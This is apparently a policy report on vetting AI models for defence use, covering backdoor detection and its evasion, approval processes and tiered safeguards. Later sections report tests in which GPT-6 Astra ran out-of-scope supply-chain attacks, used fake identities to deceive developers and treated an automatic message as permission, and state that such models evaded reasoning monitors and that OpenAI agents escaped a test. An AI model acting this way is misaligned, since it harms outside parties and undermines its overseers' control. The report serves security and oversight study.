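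In each round, test teams prepared a mixture of clean and backdoored models, and research teams submitted programs to tell them apart. The testers ran these programs on models the researchers had not seen. The two best methods were weight analysis and trigger inversion. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights. It is fast, but it worked less well on larger models. Trigger inversion searches for an input that reliably causes the bad behaviour. It needs far more computing, but was arguably the more successful method as models grew.

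The table gives the best trigger-inversion result that Reese and colleagues list for six of the rounds, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Task of the models | Date of round | Best AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying images | June 2020 | 0.91 |
| Judging the sentiment of text | March 2021 | 0.95 |
| Answering questions | September 2021 | 0.92 |
| Finding objects in images | August 2022 | 0.96 |
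| Spotting hostile network traffic | February 2024 | 0.71 |
| Large language models | April 2024 | 1.00 |

BAIT, one of the programs with a perfect score on language models, searches for the backdoor's output. A model trained to write a particular sentence when a trigger appears learns that each word of the sentence follows the last with near certainty. Given only the first word, the model tends to complete the sentence even without the trigger. BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as a first word, after a range of ordinary prompts, and looks for a sequence that the model continues with unusual confidence. In separate tests on 125 language models, it had an average AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for older methods.

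This works because the output is fixed. If a coding model inserts a different vulnerability each time, there is no single sentence to find. The language models in the competition had fixed triggers and outputs, and the testers accepted only backdoors that worked more than 95 per cent of the time.

The testers later tried the best program from each of the leading teams on 12 language models with less reliable backdoors. The four programs that had scored perfectly in the competition got widely varying results on these models, and the worst did about as well as guessing. In an earlier round on question-answering models, less reliable backdoors had made little difference, with a median drop in AUC of less than 0.05. An attacker might accept an unreliable backdoor because it needs fewer poisoned examples and has many chances to work in a model that is used daily.

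A perfect AUC means that every backdoored model scored higher than every clean one, but it also does not establish what score should make a model suspect. A department checking a single model has no other models to rank it against, so it needs a probability it can trust. On the competition's measure of how reliable a program's probabilities are, two of the programs with a perfect AUC scored 0.28 and 0.32, roughly what a program would score by giving the correct answer a probability of 75 per cent each time.

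False alarms were a problem throughout the programme. Models can learn faulty shortcuts from their data, such as associating cows with grass, and detectors can mistake these "natural trojans" for deliberate backdoors. A model that has not been tampered with might therefore fail inspection, although the department may want to know about the flaw anyway. Detectors were also sensitive to how the models had been trained, including the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step.

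An attacker can also design a backdoor to evade a known detector. One TrojAI team showed this with GRASP, a method that makes the trigger harder to find with common inversion methods but no less effective.

Reese and colleagues describe large language models as an unsolved security problem, despite the perfect scores. TrojAI did not test models with more than 7 billion weights, advanced reasoning models or agents, so the scores do not show how well the detectors would work on them. These are the systems that defence departments are now buying.

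### Scanners published in 2026

*Detecting backdoored language models at scale*, which Microsoft published in February 2026, introduced a scanner for open-weight models. Microsoft's team says the scanner uses three signs of a backdoor and rarely raises false alarms (The Hacker News, 2026). It needs no retraining of the model and no prior knowledge of the trigger or the bad behaviour. The scanner has the model generate text without a prompt, because the model may have memorised some of its poisoned training examples and may repeat them.

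*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors (87.8 per cent) and flagged none of 13 clean ones. It also found a working trigger in most but not all of six models that wrote insecure code, where the output varied. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights. Some therefore exceeded TrojAI's limit, but all were much smaller than the largest commercial models.

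These samples are small. If the actual false-alarm rate were 5 per cent, the scanner would still clear all 13 clean models about half the time. At that rate, an agency that scanned 1,000 models, ten of them backdoored, would expect about nine correct alarms and 50 false ones.

A clean scan is still useful evidence if the scanner can detect the kind of backdoor the attacker used. Suppose a department thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that a model has a fixed-output backdoor. If the scanner misses 12.2 per cent of such backdoors and never flags a clean model, a clean result lowers the chance to about 0.12 per cent. If the attacker has designed the backdoor so that the scanner always misses it, the chance stays at 1 per cent. An attacker can download an open-weight model and practise evading the scanner, so the department should not assume that the published detection rate applies to backdoors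 made by a foreign intelligence service.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested whether a model's unprompted output reveals the trigger for its backdoor. In this case, the trigger was any prompt expressing an obsession with Harry Potter. Of 512 short passages the model generated without a prompt, only one related to the backdoor. At that rate, a tester would need about 1,500 passages for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one clue, and would then have to recognise it. The trigger was a theme rather than a fixed phrase, which may explain why it appeared so rarely.

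Another scanner, described in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), compares a model's weights before and after fine-tuning. It measures how far the weights moved in different parts of the model, and flags the model if its most unusual value exceeds any seen in a set of clean models. In one run it caught all 50 backdoored models but also flagged two of the six clean ones, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. After the researchers adjusted the method for the overall size of the changes, it still caught all 50 and flagged none of the six.

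That correction needs a test on new models, because six clean models are too few to reveal even a fairly high false-alarm rate. The researchers had originally measured false alarms only on models trained with a single recipe, and a harmless change of recipe produced new false alarms. A department that receives a model from a supplier may not know which recipe the supplier used.

The scanner also caught backdoors that the researchers had tried to disguise, because its strongest signal came from layers 6 to 8 of the model, which the disguise did not affect. An attacker who reads the paper will know to disguise those layers too.

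Because inspection can miss a backdoor, Banerjee and Aarne also recommend assuming that a model may be compromised, and monitoring and restricting it in use. They suggest buying models from several developers so that staff can check one against another. This helps less if the developers collected the same poisoned web pages.

### What each party can see

The methods above depend on access, which varies a good deal among the people who might use them. The table shows what access each usually has, though a contract can change this.

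| Evidence | Outside auditor | Government customer | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to test prompts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weights and internal activity | Rarely | Yes for an open-weight model, otherwise by agreement | Yes |
| Training data and its records | Rarely | Rarely | Yes |
| The department's own files and prompts | No | Yes | Depends on the contract |

Most outside auditors can only query a model, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. The team that failed in the hidden-objective experiment had the same limitation. Such auditors can find an open political bias or a crude backdoor, but are unlikely to find a well-hidden one. Bengio and colleagues list secure access for independent evaluators as a research priority. Developers have reason to be careful about granting access to the weights, because each additional person who has it could steal them.

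A government customer that runs an open-weight model can check hashes, scan the weights and use probes. It usually cannot see the training data, so it cannot trace a suspicious result to its source. If it uses a closed model through the supplier's cloud, it may have to rely on the supplier even for the hash check. The customer's one advantage over the developer is that it knows its own files, where an attacker would have to place a trigger.

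The developer can see almost everything an audit needs, but its staff are among the possible attackers. An executive who ordered a change to the model could also influence the people who keep the logs and run the tests. A signed hash, a complete log and a clean scan from the same company are therefore less independent of each other than they look.

A department could reduce this dependence by asking for an auditor who works on the developer's premises, with access to the weights, the training data and the logs. The auditor would not need to take copies away, and could sign a hash of the exact version examined. The department could then confirm that the version on its network was the one audited. It would still have to decide who employs the auditor, and it would need a new audit whenever the developer changed the weights.

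## Official approval and testing of systems for classified use

Before US Defense Department analysts can use a commercial language model to summarise intelligence reports on a secret network, several officials must give their approval. Most of them approve the computers that host the model and the people who run those computers, and few of the steps involve reading the model's answers.

| Step | What officials examine | Behaviour or hosting? | Who decides |
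|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier checks | The company, its own suppliers and the contract terms | Neither directly | Contracting officials |
| Impact level | Whether a cloud service is secure enough for data of a given sensitivity | Hosting | The department's cloud security authority |
| Security controls | Logins, encryption, logging and software updates | Mostly hosting | Security assessors |
| Authorization to operate | The risk that remains once the controls are in place | Mostly hosting | A senior "authorizing official" |
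| Mission testing | Whether the system does its job | Behaviour | The office or command that will use it |
| Continued review | Changes, incidents and performance | Both, in principle | The system's owner and the authorizing official |

### Supplier checks

GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes two concerns specific to buying AI. A vendor may have trained its model on flawed data, and the model's performance may degrade over time. Checking the vendor's ownership and finances addresses neither concern.

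An instruction on software development that took effect in September 2026 goes further. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, teams writing proprietary software may use only AI services that have formal cybersecurity approval and meet the department's guide to AI security risks. The vendor must guarantee that it will not train public models on government data or prompts, and must let designated authorities audit how the service is used. Teams must also record which models, versions and significant datasets they used to write or test the software. If someone later finds a backdoor in one version of a coding model, the department can trace which programs that version was used to write. But the record begins when the team starts using the model, so it does not show how the developer trained it. The instruction covers only software development,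 so it would not apply to the analysts' summaries.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, directs agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify a system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. A contract clause to this effect should stop a vendor from quietly replacing the model the department tested, but it would not reveal a change that the vendor's own managers did not know about.

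### Impact levels

The Department of Defense grades cloud services by the sensitivity of the data they may hold. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) maintains the guide that sets the security requirements for each level. Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 5 (IL5)* explains that a service that meets the requirements for its level can receive a provisional authorization, which allows the provider to host the department's work. Level 5 covers highly sensitive unclassified data, including some national security systems, and level 6 covers data classified up to secret.

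Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)* describes a level 6 system as a closed environment that connects only to SIPRNet, the department's secret network. The provider must keep it physically separate from non-federal customers' systems, but software separation is enough between federal customers. Provider staff who can access the data must meet extra citizenship requirements.

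These rules make it harder for an outsider to steal the data or alter the model after installation. They do not cover what the model does, so a server that meets all of them could still run a model with a backdoor.

The War Department's May 2026 agreements cover levels 6 and 7. Outsiders can look up what level 6 requires of a host, but the department's release did not define level 7 or list its requirements. Older accounts of the cloud guide stop at level 6, which Coalfire's *DoD Cloud Computing Impact Level 6* calls the final level and an earlier MeriTalk report calls the highest. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) describes level 7 as "a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems", which presumably means top secret networks.

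### Security controls and authorization to operate

The analysts' system, with its user accounts, document store and connections to other software, needs its own authorization to operate because the cloud's authorization does not cover everything the department builds on it. The team responsible chooses security controls from a standard catalogue, such as keeping logs or locking an account after repeated failed logins. Assessors check whether the controls work and list any weaknesses they find. The authorizing official then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable and, if it is, signs the authorization.

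An official who signs the approval accepts the risk of running the system on the network, but may do so without anyone having shown that the model's summaries are accurate. An assessor can confirm, without reading any summaries, that the system logs all of them.

An authorization traditionally lasts for a fixed period, which suits software that changes slowly. The Department of War also publishes criteria and a guide for continuous authorization, which replaces periodic reapproval with ongoing monitoring. This suits a model that the developer updates every few months, provided that someone monitors the model's answers as well as the network.

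The standard catalogue was not written for language models. NIST, the US standards agency that publishes it, is preparing AI versions of the controls, known as overlays. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists five proposed uses, including AI assistants, single agents, groups of agents and the work of AI developers. In October 2026, NIST changed the project's name from "Securing AI Systems" to comply with an executive order on terminology.

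Progress on the overlays has been slow. NIST planned to release a first public draft early in the 2026 financial year, which began in October 2025. A year later, the newest document on the project's page was a January outline that NIST (2026) labels a discussion draft. The outline covers predictive AI, such as a program that scores transactions for fraud, and would be of limited help in assessing a chatbot. Even the finished overlays will be optional, since NIST says organisations may borrow "as many – or as few – suggestions as apply".

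### The 2024 deployment guidance

The most detailed official advice on protecting an installed model is *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), which the US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote with two other US agencies and the cyber security agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The NSA is responsible for protecting national security systems. The advice is for organisations that run another company's model on their own computers or in a private cloud, especially where the threat is high.

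For the analysts' model, the advice would work roughly as follows:

1. The department asks the developer for a threat model, an account of who might attack the system and how. It also examines the list of training data sources, "when available".
2. Staff first run the model in an isolated area and inspect it there, using approved AI scanners if any exist.
3. They compute a hash of each release and store it away from the model, so that an intruder cannot change both.
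4. Nobody can reach the weights alone, because access requires two people.
5. Once the model is in service, the department logs inputs and outputs, scans for signs of tampering, and keeps an earlier version ready in case it has to undo an update.
6. Before it installs a new version, it repeats the full evaluation of accuracy, performance and security.

Steps 3 to 5 protect strongly against someone changing the model after delivery. Steps 1 and 2 are weaker, because customers rarely see a commercial developer's training data and the available scanners miss some kinds of backdoor. The last step concerns behaviour, but the guidance says only that results should be "within acceptable limits" and leaves the organisation to choose the limits.

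The guidance is not binding, and it excludes organisations that use an AI system somebody else has deployed. If the developer runs the model for the department in a classified cloud, as OpenAI does, the developer or the cloud company would have to follow most of these steps, and the department would need a way to check that they were followed.

*AI Data Security*, a later guide published by the NSA and its partners in May 2025, covers the data that goes into a model. It recommends signed records of where data came from and how it has changed. It also explains that when a dataset is a list of web addresses, an attacker can buy an expired domain on the list and replace its pages before the developer downloads them. The guide recommends that whoever compiles the list publish a hash of each page, so that the developer can discard any page that no longer matches. This does not help if the page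 was already poisoned when the compiler first saw it.

### New requirements from Congress

The 2026 defence authorization act, which became law in December 2025, would turn some of this advice into requirements. Section 1512 gives the department 180 days, until mid-June 2026, to write a cybersecurity policy for AI. It also requires a report on threats and protections by the end of August, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), a machine-written summary that is awaiting review.

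Section 1513 concerns the AI that the department buys. Ferraro, a lawyer who advises defence contractors, calls it "an important first" because it requires a framework for both the cybersecurity and the physical security of that AI. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) notes that the department must weigh the costs of its security requirements against their benefits. A supplier of travel software might therefore face lighter rules than the supplier of the analysts' model.

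Section 1533 is the most relevant to behaviour. WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) explains that the section requires a department-wide framework for assessing AI models, with standards for performance, testing procedures, security requirements and ethical principles. The framework is due by June 2027, 13 months after the May 2026 agreements. In the meantime, individual offices can test the models, but they may not all apply the same standard.

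Lawfare suggests that the department may implement this framework with less emphasis on safety than the text of the law implies, because its leaders emphasize speed so heavily. It says the Pentagon and Congress agree more on cybersecurity. If so, requirements to protect the model from attackers will probably come sooner and be firmer than requirements to show that it works.

### Whether the 2024 framework is still in force

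*National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Biden, 2024), known as NSM-25, set the previous policy. A companion framework prohibited some uses of AI by national security agencies and required risk assessments and testing for others.

That framework is almost certainly no longer in force. The June 2026 memorandum "rescinds and replaces National Security Memorandum-25 and associated guidance". It does not name the framework, but it is hard to see what else "associated guidance" would mean.

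The cancellation took effect immediately, before the replacements had been written. The memorandum gave officials until 3 September to issue a governance policy for AI in national security systems. The policy should be consistent, to the extent appropriate, with M-25-21, the White House rules for other government AI. Officials had until 3 October to submit baseline security practices and standard test methods to the White House. The White House reviews these before publication, so they might not have been public even if officials met the deadline.

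The memorandum sets a general standard that AI must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines reliability as performing "as required, without failure, under given conditions", but does not specify an acceptable failure rate or how much testing is enough.

In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, Vinh Nguyen and Michael Horowitz assess the change separately. Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, sees a shift in who does the testing. Under Biden, developers could volunteer their most capable models for testing by NIST, a civilian agency. The new policy moves testing into the national security agencies and makes assurance a contract term. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, finds more continuity than change in the substance, but asks whether anyone will trust this White House to carry it out. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential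 Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the privacy group EPIC accuses the memorandum of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights and civil liberties.

If testing moves in-house, agencies can use classified documents and realistic tasks that they could not give to a civilian body. But they would also be judging a model they want to use.

### Mission testing and continued review

A mission test of the analysts' model might use several hundred old intelligence reports. Experienced analysts would list the points that a good summary of each report must include, then count how often the model's summaries left one out or invented something. Mission testing is the step that could show whether the model works, but the department's main guidance on it, a 2021 memo on responsible AI, is not binding.

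KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October 2026 GAO report on how closely projects follow that memo. GAO surveyed one official from each of ten projects, out of more than 300 AI projects in the department. The ten included tools that identify targets and process surveillance. Most teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the memo's six tenets, which include verification and real-time monitoring. However, four officials said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment.

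Ten projects are too few to estimate a rate for the whole department, and some were at an early stage, when an official might reasonably not know about later monitoring. The staffing shortfall is harder to excuse. The division that helps teach the guidelines had permission to hire ten people in 2023, but by February 2026 it had filled three of those posts, and GAO thought it unlikely to fill the rest.

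### Testing of autonomous weapons

Stricter rules apply if the AI can choose and attack targets. Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", as DefenseScoop (2023) quotes it. The 2023 version requires realistic testing, including against an enemy trying to defeat the weapon. The tests must show that the weapon works as intended and that its designers have minimised the chance and consequences of failure, but the directive does not set an acceptable failure rate.

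The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* requires senior officials to approve some autonomous weapons twice, once before formal development and again before the military fields them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff sign both approvals. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second. A weapon needs a new review if a change to its algorithms, mission, targets or surroundings takes it outside what the officials approved. If the weapon runs on a frequently updated model, someone has to decide whether each update requires a new review.

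The directive does not require a "human in the loop" and exempts cyber weapons, according to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*. An AI agent that attacks computer networks could therefore avoid this review. The analysts' model could also avoid it because it only writes summaries, even if a commander later used them to choose targets. Breaking Defense reported that Horowitz, who was responsible for the 2023 version, said it does not prohibit any particular weapon or cover science and technology work. Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that officials can waive some of the senior reviews and that key terms remain ambiguous.

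These details may already be out of date because the June memorandum ordered an updated directive by 3 September 2026. It is unclear whether the department met the deadline. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argues for updating the definitions because people still cannot agree on what counts as an autonomous weapon.

The UK has a broader rule, JSP 936, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. It covers AI across defence, from office software to weapons. Teams must assess a system's ethical risks and show through testing that it is reliable, robust and secure for its intended use. Each major defence organisation appoints a Responsible AI Senior Officer, and projects with greater ethical risk need approval from more senior people. The analysts' model would fall under a policy like this even though it is not a weapon. The US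 directive, however, names the officials who must approve a particular weapon, which makes it easier to know whom to hold responsible if the weapon fails.

### The European rules for public models

The EU's AI Act instead places duties on the company that provides a general-purpose model, whoever its customers are. The provider must document the model, give information to companies that build on it, and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of the most capable models must also evaluate them, which includes trying to make them misbehave. They must reduce any serious risks they find, protect the models from cyberattack, and report serious incidents. These duties concern the model's behaviour much more directly than the US rules on hosting do.

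The act does not apply to AI systems that are solely for military, defence or national security use. The word "solely" matters when a company sells the same product to civilians and soldiers:

- If a company sells a chatbot to the public and to a defence ministry, it has to comply with the act. The ministry's military use remains outside it.
- If a company builds a targeting system for a ministry and sells it to nobody else, the act does not apply to that system.
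- If the ministry later lends the system to the police for ordinary law enforcement, the act applies to that use.

The exclusion refers to AI systems, but the duties of general-purpose providers apply to models. If the targeting system contains a model that the company also sells in Europe, the company keeps its duties for that model. It is less clear whether a company has these duties for a general-purpose model that it supplies only to a ministry.

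A defence ministry that buys a widely sold model can therefore benefit from tests the provider already had to carry out, but those tests cover the publicly sold version. If the supplier then trains the model on military documents or removes some of its refusals, the ministry needs new tests, and the act does not require anyone to run them.

### Faster approval

Congress and the administration want new systems on government networks sooner. The 2026 defence act requires an "expedited review process" for products that need an authorization to operate, according to AFCEA, an association for military communications. The June memorandum orders agencies to adopt the most advanced models faster and close the gap between what they use and what is already available to the public.

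The clearest description of a faster approval process is for counter-drone systems. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* summarises a September 2026 directive that aims to cut approval times for tested systems to days or weeks. If one part of the department has cleared a component or accepted a test result, others must use that work to speed up their own approvals. When testing suggests that the risk is low or manageable, officials are to grant temporary or conditional approval while the paperwork continues. Commanders must weigh the risk of delay, and an official who rejects a request must sign an explanation. The directive does not cover language models, but its methods could easily spread to them.

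Some shortcuts in approval save time without losing evidence. If a cloud service already meets level 6, reassessing its locks and firewalls for every new model adds little. Developers also replace their models so often that a year-long test might approve one that is already obsolete.

Evidence about behaviour is harder to speed up, because people have to check the answers. Suppose a team can check 200 of the model's summaries a day, and finds no serious error. The rule that the highest plausible failure rate is about 3 ÷ n gives:

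| Length of test | Summaries checked | Highest plausible error rate | Serious errors a day, at 10,000 summaries a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 working days | 2,000 | 0.15% | Up to 15 |
| 250 working days | 50,000 | 0.006% | Up to 0.6 |

These illustrative numbers cover only accidental errors, not backdoors.

Fifteen bad summaries a day might be tolerable if analysts also read the original reports, but dangerous if the summaries go straight to a commander. A reasonable compromise is to approve the model quickly for analysts who also read the originals, keep checking a sample of its summaries, and allow them to go straight to commanders only when the evidence supports it. Temporary approval can work this way only if the checks are done, and GAO's survey gives reason to doubt that they always will be.

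### What the public cannot check

Anyone with an account can test a public chatbot, and outside researchers regularly publish the failures they find. The public would normally not see the authorization file or the mission test results for the analysts' model. The May announcement about classified networks did not mention testing. The June memorandum called for a classified annex, and some of the test methods it ordered may be classified too.

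Some of this secrecy is justified, since a list of a model's weaknesses would help an attacker. The number of systems that passed or failed a review would be much less useful to an attacker, but the department has kept quiet about that too. Nine months after the revised weapons directive took effect, DefenseScoop could not get the department to discuss its reviews of autonomous weapons.

GAO has access to more information than the public does, but its findings on the ten projects came from asking officials about their own work, which is weaker evidence than testing the systems would have been.

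A House Armed Services Committee draft for the 2027 defence act proposes a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities in the department. The reports could show how often approved systems fail in use, at least to officials and members of Congress who can read them. The draft also proposes a framework for deploying AI models faster.

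## When the same model serves both settings

On 1 September 2026, Anthropic released one model under two names, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which have identical weights according to their *System Card* (2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has extra safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic relaxes some of those safeguards for Mythos and gives direct access only to people and organisations it has vetted.

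Mythos fits neither category well. It isn't a public system, because a customer can't get access just by paying. A company vets the users, and a user may be a drug laboratory, so Mythos is a national security system only when an agency uses it for national security work.

### Who gets the less restricted Claude

In June, Anthropic offered the previous version, Mythos 5, to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers through Project Glasswing, in collaboration with the US government. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic admits life scientists through one verification programme and plans to admit security specialists through another. eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) reported the day after the launch that only certain US organisations had access. In its description of the two versions, Anthropic names the programmes but does not explain what applicants must prove.

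Any Claude Enterprise customer can use Claude Security, which runs on Mythos 5.1, without this vetting. It scans a company's code for vulnerabilities and suggests patches for a person to review. Anthropic restricts what the product does instead of who may use it.

Fable's cyber safeguards have the same two-stage design as Anthropic's newer Constitutional Classifiers. When the safeguards block a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it on most interfaces.

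Anthropic tries to block requests that would help attackers more than defenders. Any user can have Fable search source code for vulnerabilities, because people who have the source are more often defending it. Fable will not search compiled programs for them, because attackers more often have to work from those. So someone who pastes in a few hundred lines of network software and asks for the security holes should get an answer, even if they didn't write the code.

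### What the lighter safeguards release

Anthropic ran its cyber tests on Mythos 5.1 with all safeguards off. The table compares it with two earlier models.

| Test | Mythos 5.1 | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working exploits of known Firefox flaws, in 250 attempts | 245 | 221 | 131 |
| Top-grade exploits of flaws the model found itself in open-source software | 17 | 13 | 4 |
| Share of attempts that found any flaw in open-source software | 78.7% | 80.0% | 79.4% |

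All three models find flaws about equally often, but Mythos 5.1 is much better than Opus 5 at turning a flaw into a working attack. Fable's filters allow searching source code for flaws but block turning them into attacks, so they target the ability that has grown most. The Firefox result overstates the danger to Firefox users, because the test left out the browser's sandbox, which limits what an attack can reach.

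Anthropic did not report cyber scores for Fable because its filters consistently flagged the tests, so Opus 4.8 would have completed most of the tasks. Testers at Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours trying to get past the filters and sent over 6,500 requests without finding a universal jailbreak. In four sessions, they produced a working exploit by asking Fable for harmless-looking pieces and using a weaker model for the critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have produced comparable results without Fable. If so, the filters worked. Giving the weaker model the same tasks alone would test this expectation.

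A smaller safeguard, the standing instructions in Claude.ai's system prompt, also reduced harmful answers. Anthropic sent the model clearly harmful requests in seven languages, without the production filters. With the system prompt, 0.47 per cent of the answers were graded harmful, compared with 5.33 per cent without it. The grading was strict, and many of the answers about illegal drugs that were marked as failures discouraged drug use. Still, a department that connects to a model directly and writes its own system prompt cannot assume that the consumer product's results apply.

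In biology, the evidence suggests that lighter safeguards help experts more than novices. Anthropic reported in its June 2026 system card that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", though it fell short of the company's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses that threshold if it can replace the rare specialists such a project would need. Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1. Biology experts who tested a version without safeguards rated its help at a median of 2 out of 4, meaning it saved an expert meaningful time. The model made errors of scale and guessed at doses, which users who knew how to challenge it were more likely to notice.

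Vetted users are often experts, so a malicious one would get more out of the model than the novices in Clymer and colleagues' safety case, and would face fewer safeguards.

The number of people a developer can safely admit depends on how well it vets them. In the earlier illustrative example, the public system had one malicious user per million and one expected success a year. If lighter safeguards for admitted users raised the success rate from 1 per cent to 50 per cent, and the share of malicious users stayed the same, the developer could admit 2 million people before reaching the same expected number of successes. But people who want to do harm have a reason to apply. If 100 of every million people who pass the vetting are malicious, the limit falls to 20,000. It falls further if each success does more damage.

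Vetting also fails if someone steals an approved user's password. The model may be a weak second check, since Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepts claims of authorisation it cannot verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 does.

### GPT-6 Astra with its filters off

OpenAI also varies access by customer. ITPro's *OpenAI has paused work on its Astra AI model* describes two tiers of Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for companies and governments that do security work. Daybreak Blue gives a wider group access to general models for tasks such as analysing malware and responding to break-ins. Daybreak Red offers specialised models, including GPT-5.6-Cyber, for finding and confirming flaws.

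A security architect told ITPro that the Blue tier fixes a gap that had kept staff at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, from using frontier models while responding to an attack in July. OpenAI's own agents had carried out the attack after escaping an internal test. Hugging Face is a civilian company, so safeguards can obstruct urgent defensive work outside the military too.

ITPro described the tiers before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. In September, OpenAI said only a small group of testers would get Astra's full cyber capabilities. OpenAI had concluded that the model met its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. In one test, Astra built an attack that escaped a browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer once the browser opened a file.

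UK AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, in a simulation with the filters against cyberattacks switched off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that the model completed a supply-chain attack on targets outside the scope of the exercise in 29.2 per cent of runs. Such an attack reaches a target by corrupting software that the target gets from someone else. GPT-5.6 Sol completed one in 6.3 per cent of runs, and GPT-5.5 never did.

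Astra created fake identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to post comments disputing accurate security reviews. It often asked permission before attacking, and an automatic message left the decision to it. Sometimes it treated this message as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the message probably did not come from a person. Even after the institute rewrote the instructions to limit the scope to listed local systems, Astra occasionally completed an attack on simulated internet targets.

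This was neither misuse nor tampering, since the testers had not asked for these attacks and nobody had secretly altered the model. In its account of Astra, OpenAI treats malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model as separate dangers that safeguards have to cover. Vetting helps only with the users, because a customer's trustworthiness is no evidence of how the model will behave. A developer that turns off filters because it trusts a customer may also remove protection against the model.

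The figures of 29.2 and 6.3 per cent come from tests of two models with their filters off, so they do not show how much the filters help. To measure that, the institute would have to run Astra through the same simulation with the filters on. OpenAI designed its standard safeguards to block this behaviour. Astra may also have behaved differently because it detected signs of a simulation. OpenAI reports that in its own evaluations, Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Both results can be true, because a model can behave better on average but worse in one type of situation.

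With fewer filters, a developer has to rely more on monitoring, which also has a weakness. OpenAI found that Astra-class models could evade monitors that read their written reasoning when researchers instructed them to. Most of the evidence so far comes from tests of this kind.

Removing safeguards for a test can be dangerous. In an earlier exercise, UK AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times on simulated networks. OpenAI says the institute had disabled the cyber filters on its model and allowed live internet access so that the agents could download tools as a human attacker would. Some agents acted against real people and organisations. There were 19 such events, two involving GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involving another developer's models. In October, UK AISI published an analysis of why Mythos 5 had pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack during the exercise.

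More recent tests show why it matters who gets a version without filters. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, a later version, broke into a simulated company network in all 12 attempts. The institute had spent five months building the network and expected no model released in 2026 to succeed. The median run took about 15 hours and cost $168. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* explains that a set-up error started the models further inside the network than the testers intended, though without login details. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs, at a median cost of $429, and GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

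The institute ran these tests without the guardrails in the public versions. A real attacker would also have to get into the network and avoid any security team watching it. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), an outside evaluation, found that GPT-6 Astra could consistently exploit serious flaws but failed against fully hardened targets. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's report that the model took full control of a hardened operating system, unless the two use "hardened" differently.

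### Whether lighter safeguards make theft worse

Someone who steals a model's weights can run it on their own computers without the developer's filters, bans or logs. RAND (2024) cites an estimate that GPT-4 cost $78 million to train. Running a model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens, so a thief could generate a million tokens for $5 or less.

The theft argument is that a developer that relaxes safeguards for a trusted customer should protect the weights better, because a stolen copy with fewer safeguards does more harm. This is true of safeguards trained into the weights, but not of filters that run outside the model, because removing those filters doesn't change the weights a thief would get. Fable and Mythos, for example, have the same weights.

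Even for trained refusals, the difference may be small. A thief who took a government model that the developer had trained to refuse less, such as Claude Gov, would save the effort of removing the refusals. FitzGerald and colleagues showed that removing them can take little effort and cause little loss of capability. Anthropic also makes a "helpful-only" version of its models for testing, with no safeguards, and a thief could look for that version even if Anthropic had no government customers.

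A model's capabilities are therefore the main reason to protect its weights, but relaxed access gives attackers more ways to reach the model. If a model runs at ten sites and each has a 1 per cent chance of having the weights stolen in a year, the chance of at least one theft is about 10 per cent. Someone with a stolen login to Mythos could use the model without the weights, although Anthropic could close the account.

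Theft can also lead to tampering. An attacker with a copy of the weights can practise on it before trying to alter the original, for example by looking for the smallest edit that produces a flaw they can exploit.

RAND proposed five security levels for protecting weights. Each is defined by the strongest attacker it should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop |
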